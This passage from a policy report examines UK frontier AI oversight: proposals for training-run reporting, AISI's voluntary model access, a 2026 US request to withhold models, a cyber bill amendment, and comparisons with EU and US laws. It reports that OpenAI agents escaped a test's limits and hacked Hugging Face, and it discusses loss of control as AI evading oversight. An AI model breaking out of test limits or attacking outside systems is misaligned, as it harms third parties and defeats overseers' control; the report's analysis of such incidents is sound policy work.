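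They concede that the categories overlap. A new technique for controlling a model's behaviour is a safety measure that others could copy, but it may also be a commercial advantage. Someone would have to decide case by case which list such a technique belonged on.

Developers would receive other companies' safety information only if they contributed their own. This gives companies a reason to join that the June proposal lacked, because Mulani and Whittlestone offered developers little in return for reporting beyond a better-informed government. The leading developer would probably benefit least, since it has the least to learn from the others, even though its information would be the most useful to them. The arrangement may also attract companies that submit as little as possible in order to read what others submit.

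Kolt and colleagues describe a voluntary route and a legal route for dealing with accidental and deliberate misreporting. On the voluntary route, companies could pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they participated in good faith. They could also report anonymously to competitors, who might still guess the company from the tests it had run. On the legal route, the government could penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors could help to detect it. The legal route is considerably stronger, because companies on the voluntary route would lose their deposits only if someone noticed the misreporting, and that route includes no auditors.

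The two routes also differ on liability, which Mulani and Whittlestone had left largely unresolved. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours for the legal route, provisions that protect a company from liability arising from its participation. They cite precedents in environmental and financial regulation. A safe harbour would still need limits, or a company could escape responsibility for a known danger by reporting it.

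The design also makes better use of outside expertise than the June proposal did. Independent specialists would see the safety information itself, whereas the June proposal would have let them comment only on recommendations. Different agencies could receive the reports they were equipped to understand, with reports on cyber risks going to a cybersecurity agency, for example. But this would mean losing the single point of contact that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted.

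Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should report at fixed times or when a model reached a certain level of risk, so the 2023 proposal is more definite on timing. They also wanted the government bodies that received reports to have the legal authority to act on them, but AISI, which they named as a key recipient in the UK, had no such authority.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments first require developers by law to follow broad safety principles, supervise them closely, and write more specific rules as regulators gained expertise. They assumed that regulators had limited information and that developers' incentives did not match the public interest. On those assumptions, a government need not wait for a pilot before it legislates, because it can learn the details through supervision. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director,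 was one of the five authors, so people at the organisation that had published the voluntary proposal were now also recommending legal requirements.

### Evidence of the proposal's influence

No known official document credits Mulani and Whittlestone. Neither AISI's founding document nor the chapter on reporting in *Emerging processes* mentions them. The chapter's list of information to report resembles theirs in places. The most specific resemblance is that both include the location and provider of a developer's compute. But the UK government said it had worked with research institutes, companies and civil society groups on *Emerging processes*, and any of them could have suggested these items.

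The clearest trace of the proposal's influence is in the academic literature. Kolt and nine colleagues thank Mulani, among eleven people, for helpful comments. This shows that he helped improve their paper, but not that they based their design on his. Four of the ten had also written *Frontier AI Regulation* with Whittlestone and others in 2023, and two worked at GovAI. Similar ideas can spread through such a small group without coming from any one publication.

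Officials could also have learned of the proposal without citing it. Mulani and Whittlestone may have shared their ideas in their interviews with officials, or some of the ideas may have come from the officials.

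## Voluntary access under strain and the case for legal duties, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 AISI was regularly testing leading models before release, but only with each developer's consent. That September the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, and British ministers had no legal means of getting them. Within eight weeks the UK government had proposed legal powers that could apply to AI developers, and a Commons committee had called for many more.

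### AISI's access and the terms behind it

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, the minister for AI told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that only legislation could make access for these tests compulsory.

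In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February), OpenAI (July) and Google DeepMind (December). These are statements of intent on subjects from public services to security research, and they are not legally binding. OpenAI agreed to share technical information with AISI about capabilities and security risks, which is the closest any of the memoranda comes to the reporting Mulani and Whittlestone proposed. None of the three commits a company to report its training compute or to send updates during a model's training.

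In August 2025 about 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model in March, labelled "experimental", but did not publish detailed safety results until more than a month later. The signatories wanted Google to state, for each model, which government bodies had tested it and when. Their grievance was reasonable, but their claim of breach was weak because the Seoul text set no deadlines and did not define when an experimental version counts as a release.

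Labour ministers had once intended to go further. According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle said as technology secretary that the government would work to make the companies' commitments mandatory, and the government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says the government was already drafting a bill on frontier AI. By April 2026 the emphasis had changed. In a written answer to Parliament, Narayan said nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and he described AISI's job as building evidence for government decisions.

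When access depends on good relations, a government also has a reason to avoid quarrels with the companies it is examining, and some of those relations were personal. Sunak, who had announced the 2023 pledges, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had taken decisions in office with the job in mind (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). In 2026 Anthropic gave a global lobbying role to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

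### The White House request of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

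Anthropic had apparently complied already. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it made available only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. OpenAI declined to comment, and nobody reported that it had withheld anything.

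The White House then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, and The Straits Times brought the story to a wider audience in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI probably waited longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report appeared.

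Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had worked with the developers and Washington to "retain" access, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland. He confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement is weak evidence that AISI had received the models at the centre of the dispute.

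In September the obstacle was a request from Anthropic's home government, rather than the unwillingness to cooperate that Mulani and Whittlestone had worried about. Anthropic had given AISI models before and might well have done so again, but it put the request ahead of its arrangement with a foreign government. The request seems to have had no legal force, but because British law did not require Anthropic to give AISI access, the company took no legal risk by agreeing to it.

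A British statute would have let a company refuse an informal request from Washington by citing its legal duty, but that defence would not have worked against a formal order. Bloomberg reported that the US government had already blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, a parliamentary committee had warned that foreign powers could remove British access to key technologies, according to the Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026).

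Ministers could fairly reply that diplomacy had restored AISI's access faster than any bill could have passed. But that access depended on a decision by Washington, and Washington could reverse it again.

If Anthropic had been sending reports during training, UK officials would have lost less when they did not receive the finished Mythos 5.1, because they would already have had compute figures and early test results for it. The US government might also have objected to the reports, perhaps sooner, since they would have contained more of the company's secrets.

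Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude instead that AISI should depend less on privileged access. They want it to help build a British industry of firms that test AI systems, help set testing requirements for critical national infrastructure, and research ways of verifying what AI agents do. This work would make AISI useful even when a developer denies it access, but it would do little for foresight, because an outside firm cannot test a model it has not been given.

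### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Parliament had begun to question the voluntary approach before the White House intervened. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wanted an AI law and an oversight body "with teeth", as Woollacott put it in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

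Narayan committed to very little. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

In October ministers chose to add to a bill already before the House of Lords, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October the government announced that it would look at using the bill to deal with AI-driven cyberattacks and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines loss of control as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, and Narayan said it would "legislate wherever necessary".

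The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the same clause much more broadly. On her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, order them to test their models, and sanction those that refused. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

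The ministers' account and Smith's can both be right. An official investigating why an AI agent shut down a water company's pumps would need to examine the agent's internal workings, and so would need powers over whoever built it. How far the clause reaches depends on when officials can use those powers. If they must wait for an actual incident, the clause is a tool for investigators, but if a suspected risk is enough, it comes close to a general power to test frontier models. Secondary legislation would settle much of this, and Parliament can normally accept or reject such legislation but not amend it. That gives some force to Smith's complaint that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving peers and MPs little time to examine it.

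Even on Smith's reading, the clause is a poor substitute for training run reports. A model in training has no customers, so it cannot be critical to anyone's supply. Officials might be able to apply the clause to its developer because of an older model already in service, but neither account of the clause describes a duty to give advance notice of a training run or to report how much compute it uses.

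Narayan promised to consult the "operators who would need to deliver" the changes, which suggests that at least some of the duties to report incidents would fall on hospitals and utilities. An operator can report what an AI agent did to its systems but usually cannot explain why, because the developer holds the records of the model's training and testing. CLTR, Whittlestone's organisation, had called for an AI incident reporting system in June 2024, more than two years before the amendment.

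### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The MPs also asked how the companies work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

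The committee published its findings on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI's work as invaluable but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps in the UK's framework. Four of them bear directly on what officials know about a model:

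- **Model access:** AISI has no statutory power to obtain a model, as September had shown.
- **Pre-release evidence:** developers need not produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it.
- **Internal use:** there are too few controls on how companies train, contain and use a model before release.
- **Incident reporting:** no law makes developers disclose incidents.

The point about internal use matters most for the 2023 proposal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a duty that begins at public release would not have covered them. Under Mulani and Whittlestone's proposal, companies would have started reporting before training, so officials would have known that such a model existed. But the proposed reports did not include incidents, so a company could have complied fully without mentioning the attack.

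Several of the other gaps concern what happens after officials have information. The committee found that the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, that nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, and that whistleblowers have too little protection. None of the ten gaps specifically concerns training compute or notice of a training run, the two items developers can most easily supply early.

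Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party. This makes the report harder for ministers to dismiss as opposition politics, but its recommendations do not bind them. The committee also conceded the main difficulty, which is that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

### The government's case against compulsory testing

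On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called on developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and contrasted worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. The spending comparison is a little unfair, since most of the £2 trillion has nothing to do with safety, but it shows how small AISI's budget is relative to the industry's.

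The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He argued that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China, so a British law could not control their development and might leave Britain without access to them. "That would be counterproductive," he told the BBC, as quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026). The government preferred to seek common safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency, including a proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

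Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law that slows development or makes companies wait for British approval, because a company could release its model elsewhere first. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report. Sending officials a compute figure does not delay a release, and a developer would be unlikely to abandon British customers to avoid sending it. Compulsory access falls in between. AISI's tests take time, but developers have often voluntarily made time for them before release.

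GovAI, which published the 2023 proposal, has since measured the delays that Reynolds fears. Smith cites its finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, and she blames "regulatory friction". But the UK had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must be due to other rules, such as data protection, or to commercial choices. The EU does have an AI law, and its rate was four percentage points higher.

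If British legislation pushed the UK to the EU's rate, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all, a real but modest loss. Every release counts equally in these percentages, but losing the best cybersecurity model for two months could hurt more than losing several minor ones. The percentages also cannot be used to predict how companies would respond to a duty that no country has yet imposed.

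Reynolds's position has a further weakness. The UK had no law that developers might resent, yet AISI still lost access in September because of a decision in Washington.

### Compulsory reporting abroad

Other governments had already made some of this reporting compulsory. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report planned and ongoing training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government, along with the results of their safety tests. The order was the closest of these measures to a compulsory training run report, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

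The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing it or learning that a model will pass it, which can be before training starts. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, concentrates on later stages. It requires the largest developers to publish safety information when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, one of the subjects Byrne's committee found missing from British law.

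| | Reports on training | Access to models | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK practice, late 2026 | None required | Voluntary | None required of developers |
| UK amendment, October 2026 | None apparent | Powers to inspect and test, on Smith's reading | Powers to investigate; details to follow |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | Planned and ongoing runs above 10^26 operations | None; developers sent their own test results | None |
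| EU AI Act | Notice of models above 10^25 operations | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | None | None | Critical safety incidents |

The hypothetical training run described earlier, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would have been large enough to trigger the European duty but neither of the American ones.

Incident reporting has spread furthest, probably because it requires the least from companies that have had no incidents. Even the Trump administration, which had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, moved towards it. On 9 October 2026, its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

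These laws reduce the extra work a British reporting duty would create, since the leading developers already prepare much of the material for the EU or California. They are less useful as a precedent for compulsory access. The EU can demand access to an American company's model partly because its market has several times as many people as Britain's, so the company would be much more reluctant to leave.
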